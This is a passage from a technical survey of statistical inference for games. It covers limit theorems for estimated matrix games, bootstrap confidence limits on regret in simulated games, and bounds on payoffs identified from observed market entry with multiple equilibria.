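$$\text{minimise } c^\top h\quad\text{subject to}\quad Mh=G,\quad h_i\ge0\ \text{ wherever } x^*_i=0.$$

Here $h$ is the direction in which the solution moves. Entries of $x^*$ that are zero can only increase, so the limit is not normal in general. Klatt, Munk and Zemel earlier obtained the same limit as a sum over possibly exponentially many pieces, whereas the second program can be solved in polynomial time.

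For problems with many solutions, Liu and colleagues describe a convex set $K$ by its support function, $h_K(a)=\max_{x\in K}a^\top x$, which measures how far the set extends in each unit direction $a$. The Hausdorff distance between two convex sets is the largest difference between their support functions. They prove that the scaled difference between the estimated and true support functions converges to a random function. This also gives a limit for the Hausdorff distance, which one could in principle use to construct a region covering the whole solution set. But the limit depends on the unknown true solutions, and they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for computing the largest difference.

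A simpler confidence set, meant for practical use, starts from a solver's solution and its basis, the list of variables that may be nonzero. The researcher keeps this basis fixed and recalculates the solution for every error in $b$ within a 95% region. In the limit, the resulting set contains at least one true solution with probability at least 95%. This guarantee is weaker than covering each solution with that probability or covering all of them at once. In a shipping problem with two optimal corner solutions, which send 14 or 11 units along a certain route, the set covered one solution in some samples and the other in the rest. In a transport problem with a unique solution, coverage in 1,000 simulated samples was 92.2% with 100 observations and 94.7% with 500.

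Not all of this carries over to games. Estimated payoffs multiply the strategy probabilities, so the noise is in the constraint matrix $M$ and not in $b$. With $M$ and $c$ fixed, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true solution sets is at most a constant times the error in $b$. A game from Zhou's paper, in which both players have the same four strategies, shows how this can fail when the matrix is noisy. The table gives the row player's payoffs, one of which depends on a number $t$ and another on its negative:

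| Row player's strategy | Against first | Against second | Against third | Against fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | $t$ | −1 | 2 |
| Second | $-t$ | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The value is zero for every $t$. At $t=0$, a player's optimal strategies are all the mixtures of the first two strategies that give the first a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. For $t>0$ the only optimal strategy is $(2,1,t,0)/(3+t)$, and for $t<0$ it is $(1,2,0,|t|)/(3+|t|)$ by symmetry. If the true $t$ is zero and the researcher estimates it with error, the estimated strategy jumps between the two ends of the interval however large the sample, although the estimated value is exactly right. No limit theorem can therefore show that the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets of optimal strategies shrinks to zero.

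The result for a unique solution partly survives, because payoff noise then acts to first order like noise in $b$. Suppose the kicker has a unique optimal probability $p$ of going left, strictly between 0 and 1, and the keeper has several strategies $j$ that hold the kicker to the value. Let $d_j$ be the change in the scoring chance against $j$ per unit increase in $p$, and $Z_j$ the limiting noise in that chance at the true $p$. If no $d_j$ is zero, then

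$$\sqrt n\,(\hat p-p)\ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_h\ \min_j\,\big(d_jh+Z_j\big).$$

When the keeper's only options are left and right, $d_j$ is −0.35 for left and 0.25 for right, and the solution is $h=(Z_{\text{left}}-Z_{\text{right}})/0.60$, which is the same normal limit that the delta method gives. If standing still were an equally good third option for the keeper, the noise would determine which two of the three options matter, and the limit would no longer be normal.

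The practical confidence set does not carry over in general either, because the equations for a basis can have one solution in the estimated game and infinitely many in the true one, for example when all four scoring rates are equal. But convexity still makes a valid region for all of a player's optimal strategies easy to compute. If the true payoffs lie between $L$ and $U$, every optimal $p$ satisfies $(p^\top U)_j\ge v(L)$ for every column $j$. These conditions are linear, so two linear programs give the lowest and highest possible probability of any strategy, however many strategies there are. However, these bounds can be wide. With normal margins, the penalty data give bounds of 0 and 0.79 on the kicker's probability of going left, while testing profiles with Scheffé's cutoff gave 0.23 to 0.52.

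### Payoffs learned during play

When players learn the payoffs while playing, their actions depend partly on earlier results, so the data are not independent draws. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) studies a zero-sum game in which both players see a noisy payoff after each round, but only for the pair of actions they just played. In the contextual version, each expected payoff is a linear function of features observed before the round. For example, two competing hotels may observe a customer's length of stay before choosing a high or low price.

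Their algorithm estimates payoffs by averages, or by least squares when there are features, and then solves the estimated game with entropy regularization. The regularization gives each player a small bonus for spreading probability evenly, equal to $\eta_t$ times the entropy of their own mixture. The bonus makes the solution unique and shrinks to zero over time. (The paper's main definition prints the entropy terms with reversed signs, but its regret proof uses the signs described here.) The players also explore, so each of the $mk$ action pairs has probability at least $\epsilon_t^2/(mk)$ in round $t$.

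For the payoffs, Xiang and colleagues prove a normal limit that accounts for the dependence between rounds:

$$\sqrt t\,\big(\hat A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big)\ \Rightarrow\ N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\tilde p_i$ and $\tilde q_j$ are the long-run probabilities that the players choose actions $i$ and $j$. The theorem assumes a unique equilibrium, which ensures that the players' choice probabilities converge. The variance it gives is finite only for action pairs that the players keep using. In a two-by-two game with the exploration rate from the simulations, a pair of actions that neither player uses in equilibrium would occur an average of 0.5 times in 10,000 rounds.

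The results for strategies are weaker. The distance from the estimated strategies to the equilibrium set converges to zero in probability, even with many equilibria, and is at most of order $\sqrt{mk}/(\epsilon_t\sqrt t)+\eta_t$ up to logarithmic factors. With $\epsilon_t$ proportional to $t^{-1/4}$, as in the simulations, this bound shrinks only like $t^{-1/4}$. The results include no limit distribution or confidence region for the strategies, and the estimate approaches the equilibrium set without recovering all of it.

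For the value, Xiang and colleagues average the following quantity over all $T$ rounds:

$$\hat p_t^\top\hat A_{t-1}\hat q_t+\frac{\hat p_{t,i_t}\,\hat q_{t,j_t}}{\pi_t(i_t,j_t)}\,\Big(r_t-\hat A_{t-1,\,i_tj_t}\Big).$$

The first term is the estimated payoff from the estimated strategies. The second corrects it with the weighted difference between the observed payoff $r_t$ and its prediction. The weight is the probability of the chosen pair $(i_t,j_t)$ under the estimated strategies, divided by the probability $\pi_t$ with which the players chose it. The paper proves that the error of this average is of order $T^{-1/2}$, but does not derive the limit distribution. It leaves bootstrap confidence intervals for the value to future work.

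The theorem on the value also assumes a margin condition, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. The condition requires that either every strategy has a positive equilibrium probability, or every unused strategy stays unused in all regularized games close to the true one. The second alternative cannot hold exactly, because an entropy bonus gives every strategy a positive probability. The proof also assumes that every payoff is estimated with an error of order $t^{-1/2}$, but vanishing exploration does not achieve this rate for unused strategy pairs. Both gaps may be repairable, because the regularized probability of a clearly worse strategy shrinks exponentially in $1/\eta_t$, and its payoffs then hardly affect the value. As it stands, the proof is convincing mainly for equilibria that use every strategy.

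The main simulations use games of this kind. One is a two-by-two game with a value of 1.4, in which each player's equilibrium probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Over 500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the 95% intervals for the payoffs reached their stated coverage, and the error of the estimated value fell at about the predicted rate. The estimated strategies converged faster and fluctuated less than those from two standard learning algorithms, EXP3 and Tsallis-INF. Results were similar in a four-by-four game whose equilibrium uses all the strategies.

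Xiang and colleagues also fitted a contextual game to bookings at two hotels in March and April 2007. They treated the fitted payoffs as the truth and simulated new data from them, so they tested the method on realistic numbers, not whether the hotels play an equilibrium. Because the margin condition was hard to check, they imposed a small lower bound on the equilibrium probabilities. The estimated value was about $29.4 per transaction in favour of one hotel. The payoff is that hotel's profit when it gets the booking and minus the other hotel's profit otherwise, so the value is better understood as a difference in expected profit than as a loss for the other hotel, as they interpret it.

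### How common ties are

Exact ties are very rare in large random games. Zhou considers games in which both players have $k$ strategies and the payoffs are independent draws from one symmetric distribution with finite variance. The probability that either player has more than one optimal strategy is at most $Ce^{-ck}$, where the positive constants $C$ and $c$ depend on the distribution. If the distribution is continuous, this probability is zero at every size. (By an "exact tie" Zhou means a value exactly at the centre of the payoff distribution, which can also happen with a unique equilibrium.)

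Payoffs that take only a few values can produce multiple optima in small games. If every payoff is a win or a loss with equal probability, either player may have a strategy that wins against every opposing strategy, in which case all of the opponent's strategies are optimal. By Zhou's formula, this happens in about 1.9% of games with ten strategies per player and 0.004% of games with twenty. The probability of multiple optima is at least this high.

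Near ties are much more common than exact ties. In a large random game with $k$ strategies per player, each player leaves about half of them unused. With normal payoffs, the unused strategies' expected payoffs against the opponent's optimal mixture follow a normal distribution cut off at the value. If the true payoffs have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each estimate has standard error $s$, the best unused strategy is typically about $2.5\,\sigma/(ks)$ standard errors below the value. With 100 strategies and payoff estimates accurate to a tenth of $\sigma$, the gap is only a quarter of a standard error. The equilibrium is almost certainly unique, but the data are too imprecise to identify which strategies it uses.

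The games that researchers study are not random draws either. A tournament may include several versions of the same program, and players tend to abandon weak decks, which leaves strategies of similar strength. Many payoffs may also be exactly equal, as with trading programs that behave alike. In a similar example from Zhou, each payoff is $k$ or $-k$ with a combined probability of $1/k^2$ and zero otherwise. Each payoff has variance one, but on average only one of the $k^2$ payoffs differs from zero, so almost every strategy is optimal, however large the game. The exponential bound does not apply because the payoff distribution changes with $k$.

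## Bootstrap bounds on regret and resampled equilibria

Researchers who simulate games often want to bound how much a player could gain by deviating from a single profile they have found. This is simpler than constructing a region for all equilibria. The bootstrap gives such a bound without assuming a particular payoff distribution. It treats the observed sample as the whole population, draws new samples from it, and recalculates the gain from deviating each time.

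### Resampling the regret of one profile

Wiedenbeck and colleagues introduced the method for estimated games. The profile stays fixed throughout:

1. For every payoff with $n$ observations, draw $n$ of them at random with replacement.
2. Average the drawn observations to get a new payoff table, called a bootstrap game.
3. Compute the profile's regret in that game.
4. Repeat many times and report the 95th percentile of these regrets as an upper limit.

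One simulation run usually produces a payoff for every player, and these payoffs are correlated because the players faced the same random events. To preserve this correlation, the researcher can resample whole runs separately for each strategy profile. Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, notes that resampling each payoff separately loses the correlation. Using the same resampled run numbers for every profile is faster, but it introduces correlation between runs that were independent, unless the simulator used common random numbers. Cassell mostly used this faster method because colleagues had found that it did not harm accuracy.

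In the penalty game, the coin-tossing profile has an estimated regret of 0.035. When each rate is estimated from 200 kicks, the 95th percentile of the profile's bootstrapped regret is about 0.057. Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite-sample bound of 0.26.

The difference can be even larger. Wellman and colleagues simulated a small auction game 20 times per strategy profile and solved it. The 95% bootstrap limit on the solution's regret was 0.72, and its true regret was 0.01. A finite-sample bound that used the known variance gave a payoff error of up to 5.63, which allows a regret of about 11.3. (They used only 50 resamples, so the 95th percentile depended on the two or three largest values.)

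### How often the limit holds

Wiedenbeck and colleagues knew of no theory that would prove their limits accurate, so they tested them on games with known payoffs. For each setting they generated 1,000 random games, added noise, computed equilibria of the estimated games and checked how often the true regret fell below the limit. In symmetric games with four players, four strategies and normal noise, coverage was between 92.4% and 95.5%:

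| Observations per payoff | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 95.5% |

These are averages over random games. A method could have 99% coverage in four-fifths of games and 79% in the rest, and still average 95%. A researcher who studies one game needs to know the method's coverage in that game.

The closest evidence on this comes from a simulator of credit networks, in which players decide how much credit to extend to each other. Wiedenbeck and colleagues averaged its runs in groups of 20 to reduce noise, and treated the game estimated from all 1,000 averages as the true game. Coverage for mixed equilibria was 99.7% with 10 observations but only 92.7% with 100. This setup should have slightly raised coverage at 100 observations, because they were a tenth of the data that defined the true game, which made the actual sampling variance about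 10% smaller than the bootstrap assumed.

The limit is valid in large samples for a profile chosen before seeing the data. Let $j$ be the deviation with the largest true gain. In every bootstrap game the regret is at least the gain from $j$, so the 95th percentile of regret is at least the 95th percentile of that gain. This second percentile is an ordinary upper confidence limit for a weighted sum of averages, and it covers the true gain about 95% of the time. Ties between deviations do not affect this argument.

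In small samples, however, the bootstrap understates the noise. For a single gain with normal errors, the limit covers the true gain about 89% of the time with five observations and 92% with ten. Taking the maximum over several deviations raises the limit and can offset this, which may be why mixed equilibria did better than pure ones at ten observations.

The argument also fails when the same data select the profile. Suppose that D is truly better than U by 1.645 standard errors. In 95% of samples D looks better, and the researcher reports D, whose regret is zero. In the other 5% the researcher reports U. The bootstrap limit is then always below U's true regret, because the data that made U look good also make its regret look small. Coverage is still 95% overall, but if two players each face a separate choice like this, it falls to about 91%, whatever the sample size. Computing the profile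 from one half of the data and bootstrapping its regret from the other half avoids the problem.

### Two tied deviations

The upper limit survives ties, but other uses of the bootstrap do not. Suppose two deviations have the same true gain $g$, well above that of any other, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error $s$. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the two errors divided by $s$. The bootstrap centres its draws on the estimates, so the share of bootstrapped regrets at or below the true regret $g$ is

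$$\Phi(-D_1)\,\Phi(-D_2).$$

Over repeated samples, each factor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The 95th percentile is too low only if the product exceeds 0.95, which happens in 0.13% of samples. The 5th percentile, used as a lower limit, is too high whenever the product is below 0.05. This has probability

$$0.05\,(1-\ln 0.05)\approx 0.20.$$

A lower limit that should exceed the true regret in 5% of samples exceeds it in 20%. The two-sided 95% interval covers the true regret in only 88% of samples, and more data does not improve the coverage.

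Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, explain such failures in general. If $g_1>g_2$, small changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the two gains change their maximum by $h_1$. At a tie, the maximum changes by $\max(h_1,h_2)$, which is not a linear function of the changes. Fang and Santos prove that when the original estimates have a normal limit, the ordinary bootstrap reproduces the limit distribution of a function of those estimates if and only if the function has a linear derivative at the true values. A non-normal limit for the function is therefore a sign that the bootstrap fails. *Valuing Winners* (2026) applies this result to randomised experiments that report the effect of the best-performing treatment. In that setting, the ordinary bootstrap works if the treatments' means differ and fails if they are equal.

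The bootstrap fails because it treats a gap caused by noise as real. When the true values are tied, the larger of the two estimates is on average $0.56s$ too high. But in 16% of samples the estimates differ by at least $2s$, and the bootstrap then estimates this bias to be at most $0.05s$. Since the gap between the estimates and $s$ shrink at the same rate, the error persists at every sample size.

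Fang and Santos's repair is to estimate the derivative separately and apply it to the bootstrap draws. For regret, the researcher keeps the set $\hat J$ of deviations whose estimated gains are within a tolerance of the largest, and computes

$$\max_{j\in\hat J}\big(\hat g_j^{*}-\hat g_j\big)$$

in each resample, where $\hat g_j^{*}$ is the resampled gain. The tolerance shrinks to zero more slowly than the sampling error, so tied deviations stay in the set. Fang and Santos show that the moment-selection method of Andrews and Soares has the same form.

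Another fix is to draw samples smaller than the original, either without replacement (subsampling) or with replacement (the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap). Smaller samples are noisier, so a spurious gap between deviations shrinks relative to the noise, and both methods treat the deviations as nearly tied.

For regret, these repairs are useful mainly for lower limits. With two tied deviations, the repaired interval runs from $1.95s$ below the estimated regret to $0.76s$ above it, and each end fails 5% of the time. If the second gain is truly smaller by $s$ and this gap is still within the tolerance, the upper limit covers the true regret only 87% of the time. For larger gaps within the tolerance, coverage can fall to 78%. Fang and Santos prove a guarantee for data close to a tie, but it concerns tests that reject when the estimate is too large, which correspond to lower limits on regret. For an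 upper limit on the regret of a fixed profile, the simple 95th percentile is safer.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

Wiedenbeck and colleagues also use the bootstrap to decide how long to run the simulator. Their first procedure checks whether a given profile's regret is at most $\varepsilon$. After each batch of observations, it computes a two-sided 95% bootstrap interval for the regret. It accepts the profile if the whole interval is at or below $\varepsilon$ and rejects the profile if the whole interval is above $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it takes more samples, but only of the payoffs that affect this profile's regret.

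The second procedure searches for a profile. After each batch, it solves the estimated game and computes the one-sided 95% limit for every equilibrium it finds. It stops once at least one limit is at most $\varepsilon$ and returns all equilibria whose limits meet that threshold.

Repeated checks raise the chance of wrongly accepting a profile. Cassell illustrates this with two sequences of zeros and ones that each contain a run of five zeros. If the run comes first, sampling may stop with the conclusion that the mean is below one half, although more data might not support this. Suppose a profile has one relevant deviation, whose gain is barely above $\varepsilon$. A single check with a one-sided 95% limit wrongly accepts the profile about 5% of the time. This rises to 8% with two checks after equal batches of data, and to about 13% with five. Neither procedure adjusts for the repeated checks.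 One way to do so is to divide the error probability among them, as the progressive sampling algorithms do among their rounds.

In tests, the first procedure classified at least 97% of profiles correctly in the synthetic games and at least 92% in the credit-network games. It can still make serious errors when its overall accuracy is high. In the credit-network data without averaging, with $\varepsilon=0.05$, it classified 97.4% of the 1,000 profiles correctly. But of the 96 profiles that were true ε-equilibria, it reached a confident decision on 12 and rejected all 12.

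The lower limit is a likely contributor because it is unreliable at ties. Suppose U and D are equally good and the profile mixes them evenly. Its true regret is zero, but its bootstrapped regret is half the absolute value of the resampled payoff difference, which is almost never zero. Even if the two payoff estimates are equal, the 2.5th percentile of the bootstrapped regret is $0.016s$, where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $s$ above 3.2, the procedure rejects this true equilibrium at the first check in every sample.

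Wiedenbeck and colleagues compared the search procedure with two common rules of thumb. One stops sampling when every payoff has a small standard error, and the other when the computed equilibria no longer change. The table shows the results for the noisiest symmetric games and the averaged credit-network game, with payoffs spanning about 100 units and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Coverage is the share of profiles whose true regret was within the 95% bootstrap limit when sampling stopped.

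| Game | Stopping rule | Observations per profile | Mean true regret | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Equilibria stable | 79 | 2.64 | 96% |
| Symmetric | Small standard errors | 1,000 | 0.52 | 96% |
| Symmetric | Bootstrap limit | 94 | 0.93 | 90% |
| Credit network | Equilibria stable | 67 | 0.047 | 98% |
| Credit network | Small standard errors | 116 | 0.039 | 95% |
| Credit network | Bootstrap limit | 11 | 0.030 | 99% |

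The bootstrap rule avoided many simulations in the credit network. In the noisy symmetric games, median regret was near zero, but a few profiles with very high regret raised the mean above the target of 0.5. Coverage was low, at about 90%, in the low-noise synthetic games, where sampling usually stopped after the first five observations. Wiedenbeck and colleagues attribute this to the early stopping, and the figure is close to the 89% expected for a single gain with five observations.

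Cassell found the lowest coverage, 88%, in games where players choose among congested resources, with an average of 16 observations. Small samples alone may not explain the 90% coverage in the noisiest games, where the rule used 94 observations on average, though many runs may have stopped early. The rule returns a profile when that profile's limit happens to be low, which favours limits that are too low. A cautious user could let the rule choose when to stop and which profile to report, then run new simulations to bound that profile's regret.

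### Resampling the equilibrium itself

The methods so far fix a profile and resample its regret. A researcher can instead solve every resampled game and record how the equilibria vary. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* does something similar by redrawing the win rates of 14 decks from the Pokémon trading card game. Grimmsnarl, one of the three most stable decks, appeared in 96.5% of the redrawn equilibria, but its weight ranged from 0 to 48% over the middle 95% of redraws. Only 2.1% of the redraws recovered the same set of decks as the original equilibrium, but the most popular deck, Dragapult, had zero weight in 77.9%.

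The redraws vary around the estimated game, which already contains error, and an equilibrium can vanish after a tiny payoff change, so the last figure does not give 77.9% confidence that no equilibrium uses Dragapult. In the Top-and-Left game, Bottom and Right is a true equilibrium at which both players are indifferent about switching. It remains an equilibrium in a resampled game only if neither player's resampled gain from switching is positive, which again happens in a share $\Phi(-D_1)\Phi(-D_2)$ of resamples. A researcher who discards equilibria that appear in fewer than 5% of resamples would therefore discard this one in 20% of studies. With three indifferent players, the figure is 42%.

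The trading-card study gives a separate argument for excluding Dragapult. In a version of the game adjusted so that the two players' win rates always sum to 100%, the deck wins 45.96% against the equilibrium mixture, 4.04 points below the value of the game. Changing every win rate by up to $e$ points moves both the deck's payoff against that mixture and the value of the game by at most $e$. The study concludes that Dragapult stays out of equilibrium for any $e$ below about 2 points, and calls this threshold several times the sampling error. But the study's 95% margins of error run from 1.8 points for the most common pairing to about 9 for rarer ones.

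The argument also does not account for changes in the opponent's equilibrium mixture when the payoffs change. Suppose a player's first strategy earns 0 against Left and 0.01 against Right in a zero-sum game, while the second earns −1 and 1. In equilibrium the player uses the first strategy and the opponent plays Left, against which the second strategy would earn 1 less than the first. Changing 0.01 to −0.01 gives the second strategy an equilibrium weight of about 0.5%, although the study's reasoning implies that payoff changes of up to 0.5 could not bring it into use.

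A weaker conclusion does hold. Let $y$ be the equilibrium mixture in the estimated, adjusted game, and suppose that every deck's true win rate against $y$ is within $e$ points of its estimate. No deck then wins more than $50+e$% against $y$, and Dragapult wins at most $50-4.04+e$%. Any optimal strategy wins at least 50% against $y$, so its weight $x$ on Dragapult must satisfy

$$x\,(50-4.04+e)+(1-x)(50+e)\ge 50,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x\le\frac{e}{4.04}.$$

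If $e$ is 1 point, Dragapult's share is at most about 25% in any equilibrium. This bound holds at a given confidence level if $e$ comes from a simultaneous margin of error, valid at that level, for the decks' win rates against $y$. That margin can be narrower than the margin for a single pairing, because errors partly average out across opponents.

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) measured how often intervals from resampled game solutions fail. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they score learning algorithms with a game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the test conditions. The game's solution determines how much each test counts. They solve the game with α-Rank, which produces long-run frequencies of strategy profiles rather than a Nash equilibrium, so the evidence for equilibria is indirect. In 1,000 repetitions at each sample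 size, 95% bootstrap intervals for the scores failed 11.2% of the time with 10 observations per test and still failed 6.9% of the time with 10,000.

Jordan and colleagues' alternative carries confidence intervals for the performance data through the whole calculation, much like projection from a payoff region. It has a finite-sample guarantee and never failed in the tests. With 1,000 observations per test, however, it found no significant differences between algorithms, while the bootstrap found all the detectable ones. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, likewise warns that bootstrap intervals for such scores tend to be too narrow, and uses them only to approximate a lower bound on the number of samples an evaluation needs.

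## Payoffs inferred from observed play

When researchers see only what the players do, they have to infer the identified set of payoffs, which contains the payoffs consistent with both the observed play and the equilibrium conditions. Economists developed the main methods for doing this to study which firms enter which markets.

### An entry game with an ambiguous region

Two firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. Firm $i$ earns revenue $m_i$ if it enters alone and a lower revenue $d_i$ if both enter, and it pays an entry cost $c_i$. A firm that stays out earns zero. Both firms know both costs. The researcher knows neither but assumes they are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

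Suppose that $m_i=0.8$ and $d_i=0.4$ for both firms. A firm with a cost below 0.4 enters whatever its rival does, and a firm with a cost above 0.8 never enters. In between, a firm enters only if its rival stays out. If the firms use pure strategies, the equilibria and the probabilities of the nine regions are:

| | $c_2$ below 0.4 | $c_2$ from 0.4 to 0.8 | $c_2$ above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ below 0.4 | Both enter (16%) | Firm 1 alone (16%) | Firm 1 alone (8%) |
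| $c_1$ from 0.4 to 0.8 | Firm 2 alone (16%) | Either firm alone (16%) | Firm 1 alone (8%) |
| $c_1$ above 0.8 | Firm 2 alone (8%) | Firm 2 alone (8%) | Neither enters (4%) |

In the middle region, the market can support only one firm, and the theory does not determine which. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete, and it has no ordinary likelihood. If we count every market in which an outcome is an equilibrium, the probabilities are 16% for both firms, 4% for neither and 48% for each firm alone, which add up to 116%.

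A selection rule would complete the model. Let $s(c_1,c_2)$ be the probability that firm 1 is the entrant when either firm could be. Then

$$P(\text{firm 1 alone})=P(R_1)+\int_{R_2}s(c_1,c_2)\,dF(c_1,c_2),$$

where $R_1$ is the region in which firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium, $R_2$ is the ambiguous region, and $F$ is the distribution of costs. The function $s$ is unknown and may differ between markets, but it is a probability and so lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

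$$P(R_1)\le P(\text{firm 1 alone})\le P(R_1)+P(R_2).$$

*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) bases its method on these bounds. In the example, firm 1 is the only firm in 32% to 48% of markets.

Now suppose the researcher knows that both monopoly revenues are 0.8 but does not know the duopoly revenues $d_1$ and $d_2$. In a very large sample, both firms enter 16% of markets, neither enters 4%, and each is alone in 40%. Both firms enter whenever both costs are below the duopoly revenues, so $d_1d_2=0.16$. Firm 1 can be alone only if its own cost is below 0.8 and firm 2's cost is above $d_2$, so $0.40\le 0.8(1-d_2)$ and $d_2$ is at most 0.5. By the same reasoning, $d_1$ is also at most 0.5. Together, these conditions allow $d_1$ to be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.50, with $d_2=0.16/d_1$, and more data would not narrow this range.

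Each point in the range corresponds to a different selection rule. A researcher who assumes that firm 1 always enters in ambiguous markets gets $d_1=0.32$ and $d_2=0.50$, and concludes that competition hurts firm 1 more. If each firm actually enters half of the ambiguous markets, both revenues are 0.4 and the conclusion is wrong. The researcher cannot detect the error from the data, because the wrong model reproduces all four frequencies exactly.

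### Ways around the selection rule

One older solution, which Ciliberto and Tamer attribute to the economists Bresnahan and Reiss, is to model only the number of entrants. This works in the table because an ambiguous market has exactly one firm in every equilibrium. The method fails when rivals affect each other unequally. A market may then have room for either one large firm or two small ones, so the number of entrants is ambiguous too.

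Variables that affect only one firm's profit also help identify payoffs. Suppose some markets are so unattractive to firm 1 that it certainly stays out, while firm 2's costs there are unaffected. Firm 2's entry rate in those markets identifies its monopoly revenue, and its entry rate in markets where firm 1 certainly enters identifies its duopoly revenue. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that, with enough variation of this kind for both firms, the data identify the payoff parameters exactly, whatever the selection rule. Few real variables have effects this strong, but those with weaker effects still shrink the identified set.

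In larger games, formulas for the bounds are rarely available, so Ciliberto and Tamer simulate them. They draw the firms' unobserved profit shocks many times, find all the pure equilibria for each draw, and count how often each outcome is the only equilibrium and how often it is one of several. The first count gives the lower bound, and the sum of the two gives the upper bound.

They applied the method to 2,742 U.S. airline markets in 2001, treating four airlines individually and combining the others into two groups. With six players, each market has 64 possible outcomes. They found that large airlines affected their competitors' profits differently than Southwest and the low-cost carriers did, and that an airline's entry hurt rivals more if the airline already had a large presence at the airports.

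### Inequalities for sets of outcomes

The identified set is sharp when every parameter value in it could have generated the data. Molinari notes that the simple bounds give the sharp set when there are two firms and pure strategies. With more firms, the bounds can include parameter values that no selection rule could reconcile with the data.

Suppose there are three firms, and every market has room for exactly one of firms 1 and 2. Firm 3 enters half of the markets and stays out of the rest. The model then allows four outcomes: firm 1 alone, firm 2 alone, firms 1 and 3, and firms 2 and 3. Each can occur in anywhere from 0 to 50% of markets, depending on the selection rule. If the data show firm 1 alone in half of the markets and firm 2 alone in the other half, every outcome is within its bounds, even though firm 3 never enters and the model requires it to enter half of the markets.

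The remedy is to bound the probability of every set of outcomes. For a set $A$, let $L(A;\theta)$ be the probability, at parameter value $\theta$, that at least one equilibrium belongs to $A$. The observed outcome is always an equilibrium, so the true parameter satisfies

$$P(A)\le L(A;\theta)\quad\text{for every set } A.$$

In the three-firm example, the set containing "firm 1 alone" and "firm 2 alone" has an observed probability of 100% but an upper limit of 50%, which rules out the model. Galichon and Henry (2011), in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria*, proved that these inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if they all hold, some selection rule reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. If the data include market characteristics, the inequalities must hold for each value of those characteristics.

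A selection rule divides the probability of each market type among the outcomes that are equilibria in that type of market. Some selection rule reproduces the observed outcome probabilities if and only if, for every group of outcomes, the group's observed probability is no greater than the total probability of the market types that have at least one equilibrium in the group.

Even the sharp set can be wide. In an example from Galichon and Henry, entry is profitable only if the other firm also enters, in which case a firm earns $\theta$ minus a cost uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Staying out is always an equilibrium, and both firms entering is an equilibrium only if both costs are below $\theta$, which has probability $\theta^2$. If both firms enter 25% of markets, $\theta$ must therefore be between 0.5 and its assumed maximum of 1. The data cannot rule out $\theta=1$ because the firms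 may fail to coordinate in many markets where entering together would be profitable.

### From 254 inequalities to 16

A game with $k$ possible outcomes has $2^k-2$ sets to check, because the inequalities for the empty set and for the set of all outcomes always hold. Three firms that each enter or stay out have eight possible outcomes and therefore 254 inequalities. The six players in the airline study have 64 outcomes and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ inequalities.

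Many of these inequalities follow from others. Galichon and Henry call a collection of sets core-determining if its inequalities imply all the rest. Luo and Wang's *Core Determining Class* gave an algorithm for finding the non-redundant inequalities. Luo, Ponomarev and Wang's *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions* (2025) characterises the smallest such collection more fully and computes it much faster. It uses the equivalent lower bounds, which require $P(A)$ to be at least the probability that all equilibria lie in $A$.

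Luo and colleagues give two rules for dropping a set $A$. The first applies when $A$ can be split into two parts, $A_1$ and $A_2$, such that whenever a market's equilibria all lie in $A$, they all lie in $A_1$ or all lie in $A_2$. The lower bound for $A$ is then the sum of the bounds for the two parts, so $A$ adds nothing. The second rule applies the same idea to the outcomes outside $A$. They show that no other non-trivial implications exist.

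In the two-firm game, the first rule reduces 14 inequalities to five. These are lower bounds on the probability of each of the four outcomes and on the probability of exactly one firm entering. The bounds for no entrant, one entrant and two entrants add up to 100%, so these three must hold with equality.

With three firms, the number of inequalities that can be dropped depends on how rivals affect profits. If a firm's profit falls with the number of rivals, regardless of which ones, all the equilibria of a market have the same number of entrants. The first rule then removes every set that combines outcomes with different numbers of entrants. This leaves one set with no entrants, seven with one entrant, seven with two and one with three, so 16 inequalities replace the original 254.

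Bounding each outcome separately from below and above also takes 16 inequalities for three firms, but it does not fix the probability of exactly one entrant, so the separate bounds did not reveal the contradiction in the example with firm 3. Fewer of the 254 inequalities are redundant if the identities of rivals matter, so that one large firm can take the place of two small ones.

The smallest collection depends on which sets of equilibria can occur, not on how likely they are. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) uses this result to keep one collection for all parameter values, provided that the possible sets of equilibria do not change with the parameters. A researcher can then compute the collection once instead of at every candidate value.

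With six firms, around 1.1 million inequalities could remain even after applying the rule about the number of entrants. Galichon and Henry therefore also check the inequalities without listing them, by minimising $L(A;\theta)-P(A)$ over all sets $A$. The parameter value belongs to the identified set if the minimum is zero. With pure strategies this function is submodular, a discrete counterpart of convexity, so efficient algorithms can find the minimum. Solving the shipping problem is even faster. For estimates from a finite sample, however, the list of inequalities is more convenient because each one can have its own standard error.

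### Convex sets of predictions

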